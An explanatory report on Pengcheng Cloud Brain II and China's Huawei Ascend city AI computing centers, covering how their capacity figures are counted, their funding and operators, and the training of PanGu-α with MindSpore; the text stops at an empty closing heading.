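# Pengcheng Cloud Brain II and China's city-level Ascend AI computing centers as training infrastructure for MindSpore

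## What an AI computing center is and how its capacity is counted

Pengcheng Cloud Brain II is a large cluster of Huawei AI chips in Shenzhen, which Pengcheng Laboratory, a state research laboratory, built from 2019 onward. From 2021, Chinese cities, beginning with Wuhan, opened public AI computing centers on the same hardware. An AI computing center is a data center of AI chips, usually backed by local government, that sells or grants computing time to local companies, universities and institutes. Huawei supplied the chips and offered its own framework, MindSpore, which is open-source software for building and training neural networks. It does the same job as PyTorch, the framework most AI researchers use.

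Most published figures on these facilities come from Huawei, local governments and state media. Each is usually a single number, such as "100P", meaning 100 petaflops, or 100,000 trillion arithmetic operations per second. To judge such a number, a reader has to know which hardware and which kind of arithmetic it refers to.

### The layers of Huawei's system

The basic unit of these centers is the Ascend chip, which accelerates the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's work. Cloud Brain II and the early city centers use the Ascend 910, a training chip that Huawei launched in August 2019 (Huawei, 2019). It was rated at 256 teraflops (trillion operations per second) on 16-bit numbers, with a maximum power draw of 310 watts. Kunpeng, Huawei's general-purpose processor, runs the operating system and feeds data to the accelerators. Huawei mounts the chips in servers under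 the Atlas name and links the servers into clusters. Huawei's *Atlas 900 Computing Cluster (model 9000)* describes the largest early product, which joins thousands of Ascend 910s to provide 256 to 1,024 petaflops. Cloud Brain II, at about 1,000 petaflops, is near the top of that range.

The next layer is software. CANN turns instructions from the framework, which may be MindSpore or another, into operations that an Ascend chip can carry out. Above the framework is a cloud platform, in Huawei's case ModelArts, through which customers submit jobs without handling the servers.

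Huawei designed MindSpore to run on GPUs and CPUs as well as Ascend chips, and other frameworks can run on Ascend through CANN. An Ascend center therefore needs CANN but not MindSpore, and its capacity figure does not show which framework its users chose. Framework support matters to customers. In its 2025 report on AI computing infrastructure, *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, lists compatibility with mainstream frameworks among the criteria for a training center.

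Huawei announced this full set of products in October 2018, before the main US restrictions on the company. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars American suppliers from selling to a listed company without a license. Huawei released MindSpore as open source on March 28, 2020 (*MindSpore Officially Goes Open Source*, 2020). In May 2020 the United States extended the controls to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, this forced Huawei to stop producing the Ascend 910 at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Governments in China also wanted independence from foreign suppliers. The Shenzhen municipal government's December 2023 plan, *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, calls for domestic chips, operating systems and databases as a computing base under China's own control.

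### How it differs from a supercomputing center or a cloud data center

China's economic planning agency put AI computing centers on its list of "new infrastructure" in April 2020. That December, the State Information Center (国家信息中心), a government research body, published a planning guide for cities, *智能计算中心规划建设指南* (2020). It wrote the guide with Inspur, a server maker that had promoted the concept earlier that year and stood to sell equipment to cities that adopted it. The first three rows below follow the guide, and the last follows the Shenzhen plan, which sets a separate target for each kind of computing.

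| | Supercomputing center | Cloud data center | AI computing center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen national and local research | Cut customers' costs or raise their profits | Develop an AI industry and bring AI into other industries and government |
| Typical work | Simulation, weather, engineering, basic science | Business applications of all kinds | Training and running AI models |
| Who pays and who runs it | Government research bodies do both | Large companies or governments build it; customers pay for use | Government funds and directs; a company builds and operates |
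| Usual precision of the capacity figure | 64-bit (FP64) | 32-bit (FP32) | 16-bit (FP16) |

An AI computing center differs from a company's cloud mainly in ownership and purpose, since Alibaba, Baidu and other cloud companies also run large clusters of AI chips. It differs from a supercomputing center in the precision of its arithmetic. A 64-bit number (FP64) carries about sixteen significant decimal digits and a 16-bit number (FP16) about three. A climate or airflow simulation repeats its calculation over many steps, so small rounding errors can build up, and NVIDIA's *What Is an Exaflop?* notes that 64-bit arithmetic remains popular for such work. Neural networks tolerate less precise numbers, and hardware can process far more of these per second. The Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST(GZ), rates one of its clusters at 0.246 petaflops in FP64 and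 5.280 petaflops in FP16, more than 21 times as many.

Some newer supercomputing facilities include AI processors. Ma (2026), in *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips*, reported in April that a cluster of 60,000 AI processors had gone live at the Zhengzhou node of the national supercomputing network. Other supercomputers still have no AI accelerators, such as the one described in Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer*.

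AI computing centers and supercomputing centers are easiest to confuse in Wuhan, where the Wuhan AI Computing Center and the Wuhan Supercomputing Center stand next to each other on the same road (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025, *Wuhan’s AI Development*). The AI center serves companies, organizations and researchers, while the supercomputing center mainly serves fields such as aerospace, genome sequencing and national defense. News reports have covered the two together from the start. Synced's June 2021 report on the AI center's opening, *Huawei’s AI Computing Center in Wuhan Begins Operation*, also covers the start of construction on the supercomputing center.

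Wuhan's AI center completed its second phase in February 2022, doubling its capacity from 100 to 200 petaflops, according to China Daily's *Phase-two of Wuhan AI center begins operation* (2022). Six months later, Cheng and Liu's *Wuhan center to enhance country's supercomputing fortitude, acumen* (2022) reported that the city's supercomputing center would open with 50 petaflops and eventually reach 200. "Wuhan's 200 petaflops" could therefore mean the AI center's installed capacity or the supercomputing center's planned capacity. A later company account, Huawei's *Wuhan Supercomputing Center* (2026), puts the supercomputing center's first installation at 54 petaflops but doesn't state the precision. The precision is hard to guess because the account describes a machine for both AI and scientific computing, with Kunpeng processors and accelerator cards. The two centers' costs can also be confused.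 The 1 billion yuan investment reported in DatacenterDynamics' *Work on supercomputing center in Wuhan complete* is for the supercomputing center alone.

### From petaflops to chips and training runs

The capacity of an AI computing center is normally a theoretical peak: the number of chips multiplied by the rating of each. Division recovers the number of chips. At 256 teraflops per Ascend 910,

100 petaflops = 100,000 teraflops, and 100,000 ÷ 256 ≈ 390 chips.

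The chips alone would draw about 120 kilowatts at full power. The chip count is approximate because Huawei made several versions of the Ascend 910. CSET found five, the fastest rated at 320 teraflops, and a 100-petaflops center would need only about 310 of those.

No training run reaches the peak. Chips wait for data to load, for results from other chips and for the scheduler. Engineers express what is left as model FLOPS utilization (MFU), the share of the theoretical peak that a training run turns into useful computation. CAICT surveyed Chinese practice and concluded that 40 to 50% is good and that most clusters do worse. At 40%, a 100-petaflops center that gives all its chips to one job for 30 days (2.59 million seconds) performs

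10^17 × 0.40 × 2.59 × 10^6 ≈ 1.0 × 10^23 operations.

The 100-petaflops center would take three months to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or word fragments. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and OpenAI's published total for GPT-3 is 3.1 × 10^23 operations.

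Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025, required much more computation. CAICT lists it with 235 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens. Only about 22 billion of those parameters are active for any one token, as the full name, Qwen3-235B-A22B, indicates. The rule applies to the active parameters, and using all 235 billion would overstate the work tenfold. With 22 billion, training takes about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, or nearly four years of the same center's time. GPT-4, released in 2023, required even more. CAICT repeats an estimate that training used 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 100 days. At the A100's 312 teraflops and 40% MFU, that comes to 2.7 × 10^25 operations, or 21 years of the center's time.

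These calculations agree with CAICT's matching of centers to tasks. CAICT considers around 100 petaflops enough to run models and to train or fine-tune (adapt to a particular use) those with up to roughly ten billion parameters. For pretraining a model with a hundred billion parameters or more, it calls for a cluster of at least ten thousand high-end chips and a capacity measured in exaflops (one exaflop is 1,000 petaflops). By that standard, most of the early city centers were suited to adapting models, and only a center on the scale of Cloud Brain II could plausibly train a large one from scratch.

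Linear speedup and occupancy are also percentages and can be mistaken for MFU. Linear speedup compares a cluster's performance with that of one server multiplied by the number of servers. The Chinese chip designer Moore Threads reaches 91% on this measure, according to CAICT, but a cluster can score well even if every chip in it runs far below its peak. Occupancy is the share of a center's capacity that customers rent or use, and a fully rented center can still have a low MFU. Official "utilization" figures may measure something different again. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the industry ministry's national rate as 71.4% in July 2026 but does not define it. The Beijing municipal government's data center glossary, *名词解释*, defines utilization as the share of equipment racks in use.

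### Common errors in capacity claims

Official formulas can lead readers to add capacities measured at different numerical precisions. The glossary in Shenzhen's plan defines total computing power as the sum of general, AI and supercomputing capacity, although the plan counts these in FP32, FP16 and FP64 respectively. Adding its 2025 targets of 14, 25 and 2 exaflops would give 41 exaflops, a total that doesn't measure capacity at any single precision.

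Newer chips make capacity figures even harder to compare, because vendors now advertise them in 8-bit or even 4-bit arithmetic. At a Shanghai trade show in July 2026, Huawei displayed a system of 1,024 Ascend 950-generation chips. 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, reported its capacity as 1 exaflops in FP8 or 2 exaflops in FP4. The chip runs FP8 at twice its FP16 rate, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, so the system delivers about half an exaflops in FP16. That is about half of Cloud Brain II's 1 exaflops at the same precision, although the advertised 2 exaflops makes the new system look twice as powerful.

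Ratings at the same precision may also be calculated differently. The Ascend 910B has a top rating of 400 teraflops, compared with 320 for its predecessor, the 910, but CSET attributes a quarter of that gain to a change in which parts of the chip Huawei counts. Under the newer method, the 910 would rate 340 teraflops. The 910B is also easy to confuse with the "910 B", with a space, which is a version of the first-generation chip.

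Planned capacity is sometimes reported as installed. Wuhan's supercomputing center, for example, has 54 petaflops installed and 200 planned. The 30 exaflops that Hannas and colleagues give for the whole city in 2025 is a projection, and the 62 exaflops that CAICT reports for Shenzhen in March 2025 includes sites still under construction. Nationally, Xinhua's *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026) puts AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops (FP16) at the end of June 2026. The 9,800 exaflops in TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) is a government target.

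Some cities run platforms that broker time on many separate facilities, and their pooled capacity can be reported as if it were one machine. CAICT counts 3,555 petaflops from 20 centers on Wuxi's platform, but 524 of those petaflops are outside the city, where another government may count them too. A customer cannot easily train one large model across such a pool, which is why CAICT treats the size of the largest single cluster as a separate criterion.

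The sources' comparisons with personal computers are of no use for measuring a center, because the implied capacity of one machine ranges from 0.5 to 2 teraflops. Synced likened the Wuhan AI center's first 100 petaflops to 50,000 high-performance PCs, or 2 teraflops each. Cheng and Liu likened the supercomputing center's 50 petaflops to 100,000 high-performance computers, or 0.5 teraflops each, although China Daily had already used the same number of computers for the AI center at 200 petaflops. The Shenzhen and Beijing glossaries equate 1 exaflops with 2 million laptops, or 0.5 teraflops each, yet the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing's Largest Single Intelligent Computing Cluster Unveiled* (2025) equates 10 exaflops with 5 million notebooks, or 2 teraflops each. Huawei's Atlas 900 page gives one figure, 500,000 PCs, for its entire range from 256 to 1,024 petaflops.

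China Daily's notice on the second phase of the Wuhan AI center gives its capacity as 200 "petahash per second". Hashes are the unit of cryptocurrency mining and cannot be converted to floating-point operations. The writer almost certainly meant petaflops, since the figures match the center's other reported capacities. Chinese sources also count in 亿亿次, or units of 10^16 operations, each worth ten petaflops. CAICT reports 142 of these units for a carmaker's computing center, which is 1.42 exaflops. A translator who reads the unit as one petaflops will understate the capacity by a factor of ten.

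## Pengcheng Cloud Brain II: funding, hardware and the models trained on it

Pengcheng Laboratory owns Cloud Brain II. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports in its short profile *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)* that the governments of Guangdong province and Shenzhen set up the laboratory in 2018. According to MERICS, the laboratory pools talent, funding and computing equipment for AI research, including research by outside companies. Its director, Gao Wen, is also at Peking University.

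The founders' identity shows that the money is public, but not how much they spent. 深圳市发展和改革委员会's *深圳市2026年重大项目清单*, the city planning agency's list of major projects for 2026, has two entries for the current Cloud Brain facility. One is for the facility itself, under the laboratory's name, and the other is for the building works, which the laboratory shares with a development company for Shenzhen's Guangming Science City. The list gives no costs for either.

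### From 100 to 1,000 petaflops

The first Cloud Brain ran on Nvidia chips. In November 2019 the laboratory and Huawei launched phase 1 of Cloud Brain II on Huawei's Atlas 900 hardware. ChannelDrive's *AI Clusters*, a trade-press report on the launch, puts the capacity of phase 1 at 100 petaflops and the planned total at 1,000.

The larger figure was still a target ten months later. Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020) reported in September that the project had settled on a 3,011-square-meter site in an industrial park in Nanshan district, where the developers hoped to reach 1,000 petaflops. The newspaper already called Cloud Brain II the world's largest AI computing platform.

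By mid-2021 the expansion was in place. Gao, in *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, a set of slides that includes results from June 2021, lists 4,096 AI processors at 256 teraflops each:

4,096 × 256 = 1,048,576 teraflops ≈ 1.05 exaflops.

The advertised 1,000 petaflops is therefore a theoretical peak. At 310 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 1.3 megawatts at full power.

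The slides also describe 512 servers, which works out to eight Ascend chips and four Kunpeng processors in each. Much of the engineering went into the network, because chips that train one model together must exchange results at every step. The designers raised the speed of each server's data links from 25 to 100 gigabits per second. They also added 48 switches so that all the servers could communicate at full speed at once. The connections between groups of servers in the earlier design could carry only half that traffic.

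### Benchmark results and a national prize

Gao's evidence for the cluster's performance comes mainly from MLPerf, a set of standard tests that measure how long a system takes to train a given model to a required accuracy. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, 1,024 Ascend 910s took 0.65 minutes and 1,024 Nvidia A100s took 0.58. The Ascend chips had 82% of the A100s' rated capacity and reached 89% of their speed, so they made slightly better use of their rated capacity on this task. Training took 1.75 minutes on 256 Ascend chips, so four times as many chips trained the model only 2.7 times as fast.

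On BERT, a language model, Gao ranks Cloud Brain II first among systems of 256 chips, with 2.69 minutes against 3.36 for Nvidia's A100 and 3.77 for the older V100. This ranking is weak evidence because, according to the slide's labels, the laboratory's time comes from MLPerf version 1.0 and both Nvidia times come from version 0.7, an earlier round. The version 1.0 results on the same slide include 1,024 A100s at 0.73 minutes. If speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, 256 A100s would need 2.92 minutes. Real systems lose efficiency as they grow, so the true time would be shorter and could well beat the laboratory's.

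Gao also cites a storage ranking as evidence that the cluster's data throughput was "internationally leading". Shenzhen Special Zone Daily's *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新* (2026) used the same phrase five years later to describe the platform's standing at that time. The article covered a first prize in China's national science and technology progress awards, which the laboratory received in July 2026 with Huawei, Peking University, Tsinghua University and others.

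The newspaper calls Cloud Brain II the first AI computing system of its size to be entirely domestic. The chips' manufacture probably wasn't domestic, since TSMC made the Ascend 910 in Taiwan. The newspaper also credits the project with leading the construction of 25 AI computing centers, in Beijing, Wuhan and elsewhere, and with supporting more than half of China's large models. It doesn't explain the basis for either figure.

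### How MindSpore split PanGu-α over 2,048 chips

PanGu-α, a Chinese language model from 2021, is the main example of MindSpore at this scale. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes versions with 2.6 billion, 13 billion and 207 billion parameters, and rounds the largest to 200 billion. The researchers used Huawei products at every level: Ascend 910 chips, CANN, MindSpore and the ModelArts platform. The run used 2,048 chips, half of Cloud Brain II.

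The largest version, with 200 billion parameters, could not fit on one chip. At four bytes each, the parameters take up 800 GB, close to the 750 GB that Zeng and colleagues give. An AI chip of the time held 30 to 40 GB, so the parameters alone would fill 19 to 25 chips. Training also requires storing three more numbers for each parameter: a gradient, which indicates how to adjust the parameter, and two records of earlier adjustments kept by the team's optimizer, Adam. If each number takes four bytes, the total is about 3,000 GB.

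MindSpore's Auto-parallel module combines five methods to deal with this. Zeng and colleagues describe all five as forms of parallelism, although one of them, rematerialization, saves memory without dividing work between chips.

| Method | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gives each copy of the model a different share of the training examples | The copies must combine their gradients before each update |
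| Op-level model parallelism | Cuts the large matrices inside a layer into slices, one per chip | Chips must exchange partial results within the layer |
| Pipeline model parallelism | Places successive groups of layers on different chips | Each group must pass its results to the next |
| Optimizer model parallelism | Divides the optimizer's records among the copies of the model | The copies must communicate more |
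| Rematerialization | Discards intermediate results and recomputes them later | The chips must do extra computation |

The team arranged the work to suit the network, which is fastest between chips in one server, slower between servers in a rack and slowest between racks. Slices of the same layer exchange data constantly, so the team put all eight on one server. It divided the model's 64 layers into 16 pipeline stages of four layers each and spread these over the servers in a rack. Each rack then held a full copy of the model on 16 × 8 = 128 chips. The copies in different racks worked on different data, and much of their communication could take place while the chips were still computing. In total:

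16 pipeline stages × 8 model slices × 16 data slices = 2,048 chips.

With this split, each chip holds about 6 GB of parameters, or 23 GB with gradients and optimizer state. Dividing the optimizer state among the 16 copies of the model reduces the total to about 12 GB per chip, which leaves room for intermediate results.

Auto-parallel automates part of this. A researcher writes the model as if for a single chip and adds short annotations that specify how to slice each operation. MindSpore then determines what data the chips must exchange and inserts the communication steps. In 2021 people still had to choose the slicing, and Zeng and colleagues left an automatic search for the best strategy to future work.

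Partway through training, the team cut the run to 1,024 chips to free the rest for other experiments. Zeng and colleagues report neither the length of the run nor its MFU, and their figures conflict on how much text it covered. The quantities in their data table add up to about 259 billion tokens, but multiplying their listed training steps, batch sizes and sequence length gives about 409 billion. PanGu-α shows that MindSpore could train one model across 2,048 Ascend chips, but not how efficiently it did so.

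### How good PanGu-α was

Zeng and colleagues compared the three versions by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 15 is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Version | Training dataset | Share of web pages in the training mix | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion | 100 GB | 10% | 19.33 |
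| 13 billion | 100 GB | 10% | 17.69 |
| 200 billion | 1 TB | 63% | 15.59 |

The PanGu-α paper presents the results as evidence that larger PanGu-α models are better. However, the test text came from Common Crawl, the public collection of web pages that also supplied 63% of the largest version's training mix. Some of that version's advantage may come from training on similar text. The two smaller versions share a data mix, so the drop from 19.33 to 17.69 is better evidence for the effect of size, though the 13-billion-parameter version also trained on more tokens.

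Zeng and colleagues report scores on standard language tasks only for the two smaller versions. By Gao's count, the 2.6-billion-parameter version beat CPM, a Chinese model of the same size, on 11 of 16 tasks when neither model was given examples and on 13 when both were given a few. For the 200-billion-parameter version, Zeng's team provides only sample texts and its own assessment. The team judged roughly 90% of the output acceptable in the model's best uses, such as poetry and summaries, but found irrelevant, repetitive or illogical sentences in its longer answers to questions.

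The team also acknowledged that all three models were under-trained, since their error was still falling when training stopped. Even by the higher count of 409 billion tokens, the largest version was trained on about two tokens per parameter, compared with about 150 for Alibaba's later Qwen3, which is of similar total size.

### Other models and users

PanGu-α belonged to a series of five large models that Gao presented in 2021. The others dealt with images, mixed media, multiple languages and graph networks. The laboratory later developed another large language model, PengCheng Mind. GDToday's *Peng Cheng Laboratory unveiled Peng Cheng · Nebula System* (2023) describes a research platform for remote sensing and astronomy that also runs on Cloud Brain II.

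MERICS reports that Cloud Brain also helped Huawei and Baidu train language models, and that by 2025 the laboratory was using it to run DeepSeek's R1 on Chinese chips. Baidu and the laboratory jointly developed ERNIE 3.0 Titan. MERICS doesn't identify the framework they used, but Baidu has its own competing framework, PaddlePaddle, and would have had little reason to choose Huawei's MindSpore, since CANN allows other frameworks. If Baidu did use PaddlePaddle, the cluster could support very large training runs without MindSpore.

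The laboratory also used the cluster to enlarge MindSpore's model library. Most published models had been written for other frameworks and had to be converted to run in MindSpore. In 2021 OpenI, an open-source community with close ties to the laboratory, organized events at which developers converted models in batches on Cloud Brain II, tuned them for speed and accuracy, and submitted them for acceptance tests before publication. After three rounds, Gao counted more than 70 models from these events, over 60% of the converted models in MindSpore's library, which then held about 115 of them.

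Developers had other incentives to try the system. OpenI set aside at least 10 million yuan to reward them over three years from 2020. More than 5,000 contestants in a national software competition were to get access to over 80 petaflops of Cloud Brain II, about 8% of its capacity, for a set of 35 tasks.

Gao also hoped to attract city governments by letting outsiders train models on government data without seeing it. A developer would write a program using sample data, the laboratory would run it on the full records, and reviewers would check the results before releasing them.

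### The Entity List and Cloud Brain III

The United States added Pengcheng Laboratory to its Entity List on January 6, 2025, more than five years after adding Huawei. The license requirement covers everything subject to US export rules, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial.

In *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security gives the same reasons for listing the laboratory and six other Chinese organizations. It accuses them of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernization, and of ties to work such as hypersonic weapons development. The notice doesn't specify which of these activities the laboratory took part in, and it doesn't mention Cloud Brain. MERICS reports that the Chinese military is believed to practice offensive operations on the laboratory's cyber range, a simulated network for cybersecurity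 training.

The listing probably had little effect on the laboratory's supply of AI chips, since the laboratory had already chosen Huawei for its next machine. Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023) reported that Gao had announced Cloud Brain III would use the Ascend 910C and have up to 16,000 petaflops.

睿思网's *鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026), from a Chinese infrastructure news site, reported in October that 10,000 petaflops of that capacity had entered trial operation while construction continued. The remaining 6,000 are still planned. The site describes the hardware as Chinese but doesn't name the chip, so it doesn't confirm that the laboratory kept to the 910C.

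Cloud Brain III had already set a storage record in June 2026, when it scored 603,334 on the IO500, a ranking of storage systems for high-performance computing, and took first place on both the overall and research lists. *603334分，斩获双料第一* (2026), an article in China's official science newspaper, 科技日报, reports that the system can move more than 100 terabytes of data per second. That speed helps keep the chips supplied with data, but the IO500 does not measure how fast they train a model.

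Cailian Press's *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026) repeats the target of 16,000 petaflops without stating the numerical precision. If the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, the finished Cloud Brain III will have about 16 times the capacity of Cloud Brain II. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, and the chips run 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, the increase in 16-bit capacity will be about eightfold.

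## The city centers: who pays, who runs them and what capacity they claim

Usually, a city or district government decides to build a center, and a state-owned investment company pays for it and owns it. Huawei supplies the equipment and software. An operator sells the computing time, and the government may lower the price with subsidies or vouchers that cover part of a customer's bill. Public sources document the government's decision and Huawei's part fairly well, but they contain much less information about who owns the centers and what Huawei charged.

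### From the government's decision to the customer's bill

A district government often makes the decision. Tianjin's center is a joint project of Huawei and the city's Hebei district, which shares its name with the neighboring province. *Huawei helps build a new AI computing center* (Li) puts the total investment at up to 1.27 billion yuan ($185 million). In Xuchang, a city in Henan province, the city government itself signed with Huawei. *Huawei to Help Build AI Center in China's Henan Province* (Liao, 2021) reported a planned investment of 1.5 billion yuan. Neither report breaks the sum down by contributor.

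A more detailed account of how a city pays for computing comes from a different project in Xuchang, an ordinary cloud data center with only a few GPU servers. The Xuchang government (2025) published its financing plan, which has a budget of 610 million yuan:

| Source of money | Million yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose bonds, which local governments issue for projects that should earn revenue | 384.6 | 63% |
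| Bank loan | 120.0 | 20% |
| The company's own funds | 105.4 | 17% |

The company that builds, owns and runs this data center belongs, through a parent company, to the city's finance bureau. It has to hand its revenue to the bureau, which arranges repayment of the bonds. Revenue is forecast at 2.98 billion yuan over 14 years, or about 213 million a year, which is more than a third of the construction budget. If the repayment money doesn't arrive, the finance authorities can take it from related budget funds, so the public bears much of the risk of an empty data center. Xuchang's Ascend center is a separate project and the city may have financed it differently, but any center financed with such bonds carries the same risk.

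Beijing's center is an exception because Huawei was a founder as well as the supplier. Ukranews' *Beijing launches first AI computing center*, which carries a Xinhua report, lists the founders as Mentougou district, Huawei and the ZGC Group, a state-owned developer of the city's Zhongguancun technology district. China Daily's *Beijing Ascend Artificial Intelligence Computing Center launched* (2023) describes the center as market-run but doesn't give each founder's share.

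CAICT surveyed telecom companies, local state-owned platforms and private suppliers and found that they usually charge for pretraining by the server per month, and for fine-tuning and running models by the chip-hour. In Wuhan and Beijing, public help also came in kind. Wuhan's AI center and supercomputing center jointly issued a plan that gave partners computing time on Ascend 910 and Nvidia A100 chips, according to China Daily's *Wuhan issues large AI model incentive plan* (2023). Because the plan covered both centers, the A100s may have been in the supercomputing center. In Beijing, Mentougou district and Huawei donated Ascend equipment to 21 companies and research institutions, which could then do some of their work without renting time.

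### "One center, four platforms"

Huawei offered cities an industrial policy along with the hardware. The standard package was "one center, four platforms", and Dalian, a port in northeastern China, signed up for it in July 2021. 张阳 (2021), in *东北首个人工智能计算中心落户大连*, reported the agreement for the news site Huanqiu. The center was to support four activities:

- a public computing service for local users
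- help for companies that turn AI models into products
- a program to attract AI companies and build up a local industry
- joint research and the training of engineers

Huawei's partner in Dalian was Jinpu New Area, a development zone. Huawei's contribution included Ascend chips, servers, clusters and MindSpore, and technical support for liquid cooling. Beijing later adopted the same four platforms. Chengdu's version had three, according to CIO World Asia's *Huawei's Prefabricated Modular DC Solution Contributes to a Green Digital Chengdu* (2022), a promotional article. In Chengdu, Huawei also supplied the prefabricated building modules, power equipment and cooling controls.

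When Dalian signed, Xu Yingtong, who ran Huawei's Ascend business, argued for government-led centers because computing was expensive and small, scattered installations sat idle too often. Xu said governments had the motive to invest on a large scale and that the public would trust them on prices and data security. Sharing can reduce idle time because different users need the chips on different days, but only if there is enough local demand. Xu was also speaking for the company that would sell the equipment. Four years later, CAICT still found wide differences in how heavily centers were used, and said that those led by local state-owned companies in particular needed to deliver more.

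Cities saw the centers as a chance to build an industry. Dalian's 2019 AI plan aimed for an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan by 2030. In Xuchang, Huawei was already working with a local company to make servers and personal computers with Huawei's Kunpeng processors. Huawei gained an immediate sale and, through the product and training programs, a supply of developers who knew its tools. MindSpore was included in the package, so a city could acquire it even if no local customer had asked for it.

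张阳 reported that by July 2021, centers were open in Shenzhen and Wuhan and under construction in Chengdu, Xi'an and Henan province. More than 20 cities were planning one, including Shanghai, Nanjing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou.

### Wuhan: from 100 to 400 petaflops

Construction in Wuhan began in January 2021 and the center opened in May with 100 petaflops, according to China Daily's *Wuhan AI Computing Center leads China's computing development* (2021). Huawei says the work took less than 120 days, half the usual time. By September, reported demand for the center's computing power had passed 200 petaflops, twice its capacity. That figure, which helped justify a second phase, comes from the development zone's own website, which China Daily republished. The expansion brought capacity to 200 petaflops in February 2022, when a staff member said the center was ready to expand again at any time.

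The next reported increase came more than two years later. Hannas and colleagues write that capacity reached 400 petaflops in September 2024, and CAICT gave the same total in November 2025. The last 200 petaflops would require about 780 of the original Ascend 910 chips or 500 of the faster 910B. The newer 910B is more likely because Huawei had lost access to TSMC in 2020.

The city government initiated the center, and the East Lake High-tech Development Zone, also called Optics Valley, carried out the project. China Daily names no owner and gives no contract price. Data Center Dynamics identifies Hubei Science Technology Investment Group and Wuhan Industrial Investment Development Group as the investors in the 1-billion-yuan supercomputing center next door. Local state investors like these are the obvious candidates to have funded the AI center, but Data Center Dynamics doesn't link either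 company to it.

The operator is just as hard to identify. China Services Info's *Wuhan computing centers serve industries* (2023) quotes the center's operation manager, Chen Bin, but does not name his employer. The article confirms that the center sells computing time, which a small local company, Handleray, had been buying since 2022.

### Other cities' capacity

The table gives capacity in petaflops. A dash means that the source listed gives no figure or name.

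| Center | Status | Public partner or funder | Installed | Planned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | Opened May 2021 | City government and East Lake zone | 400 (September 2024) | – | Hannas and colleagues; China Daily |
| Xuchang | Agreement reported February 2021 | City government; 1.5 billion yuan planned | – | – | Liao |
| Dalian | Agreement July 2021; open by 2025 | Jinpu New Area | – | – | 张阳; CAICT |
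| Chengdu | Under construction July 2021 | Chengdu Hi-Tech Zone | – | – | 张阳; CIO World Asia |
| Beijing | Launched February 2023 | Mentougou district and ZGC Group, with Huawei | – | 500, later 1,000 | China Daily; Ukranews |
| Tianjin | Inaugurated March 2023 | Hebei district, with Huawei; up to 1.27 billion yuan | – | 300 | Li |
| Hangzhou | Open by 2025 | – | – | – | CAICT |
| Chongqing | Open by 2025 | – | – | – | CAICT |

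Only Wuhan has a clear installed figure. Xinhua presents Beijing's "248P" as the computing power the center offers, but China Daily explains it as the amount the first 47 clients expected to use. Tianjin's 300 petaflops is the plan for the whole center, and builders finished the first phase in December 2022. Li's report gives the day of the inauguration but not the year, though the exchange rate it uses fits 2023.

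In some cities, the largest Ascend facility now belongs to a telecom company instead of the city. China Mobile, which the central government controls, built Jiangsu province's first 10,000-chip cluster in Nanjing. According to 紫牛新闻's *昇腾AI赋能江苏百业* (2026), the company's Jiangsu branch had 25,000 petaflops by September 2026, using Ascend and other chips. In Wuhan, China Mobile's center is also larger than the city's own, with a claimed 1,500 petaflops according to Hannas and colleagues.

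### What C2NET connects

China Computing NET (C2NET) links AI computing centers and supercomputing centers so that users can run jobs remotely. Cheng and Liu reported in August 2022 that it connected facilities in Beijing, Xi'an, Nanjing and Qingdao, and that the Wuhan Supercomputing Center had just joined. They did not describe any job that used the network.

C2NET is distinct from "east data, west computing", a government program that builds data centers in eight regions to process data from the crowded east in the less developed west. By mid-2024, the central government had invested 43.5 billion yuan in that program and other investors had added more than 200 billion, according to Che in *China invests US$6.1 billion in data centre infrastructure*.

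Sending a whole job to a center with free chips is relatively simple, because the network only has to move the program and data there and the results back. Splitting one training run between centers is much harder, because centers that each hold a copy of the model must combine their gradients at every update. For a model with 200 billion parameters, each copy produces 400 GB of gradients at two bytes per parameter. A link of 100 gigabits per second, the speed of a server's data links in Cloud Brain II, would take 32 seconds to carry that one way. The chips would wait for much of that time unless engineers compressed the data or overlapped the transfer with computation.

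Telecom companies have shown that training across separate sites can work. CAICT reports that China Unicom trained a model across 300 kilometers at over 95% of the efficiency of a single cluster, although the link between sites had less than a sixteenth of the bandwidth inside them. China Mobile reached over 98% with a 70-billion-parameter model in another trial. The companies ran these tests themselves on their own networks, and an ordinary city center may not have such links.

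Cities have set up their own platforms to find customers for spare capacity. Wuhan launched one with the Wuhan Data Group in July 2024 to coordinate computing in the city and surrounding areas, according to China Daily's *Wuhan Computing Power Public Service Platform established in Optics Valley* (2024). Shanghai's platform offers more than 18,000 petaflops, some of it as far away as Xinjiang. The sums can be small; CAICT reports that Wuxi's platform had served 17 companies for a total of 24 million yuan, or about 1.4 million each.

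### The centers beside newer clusters

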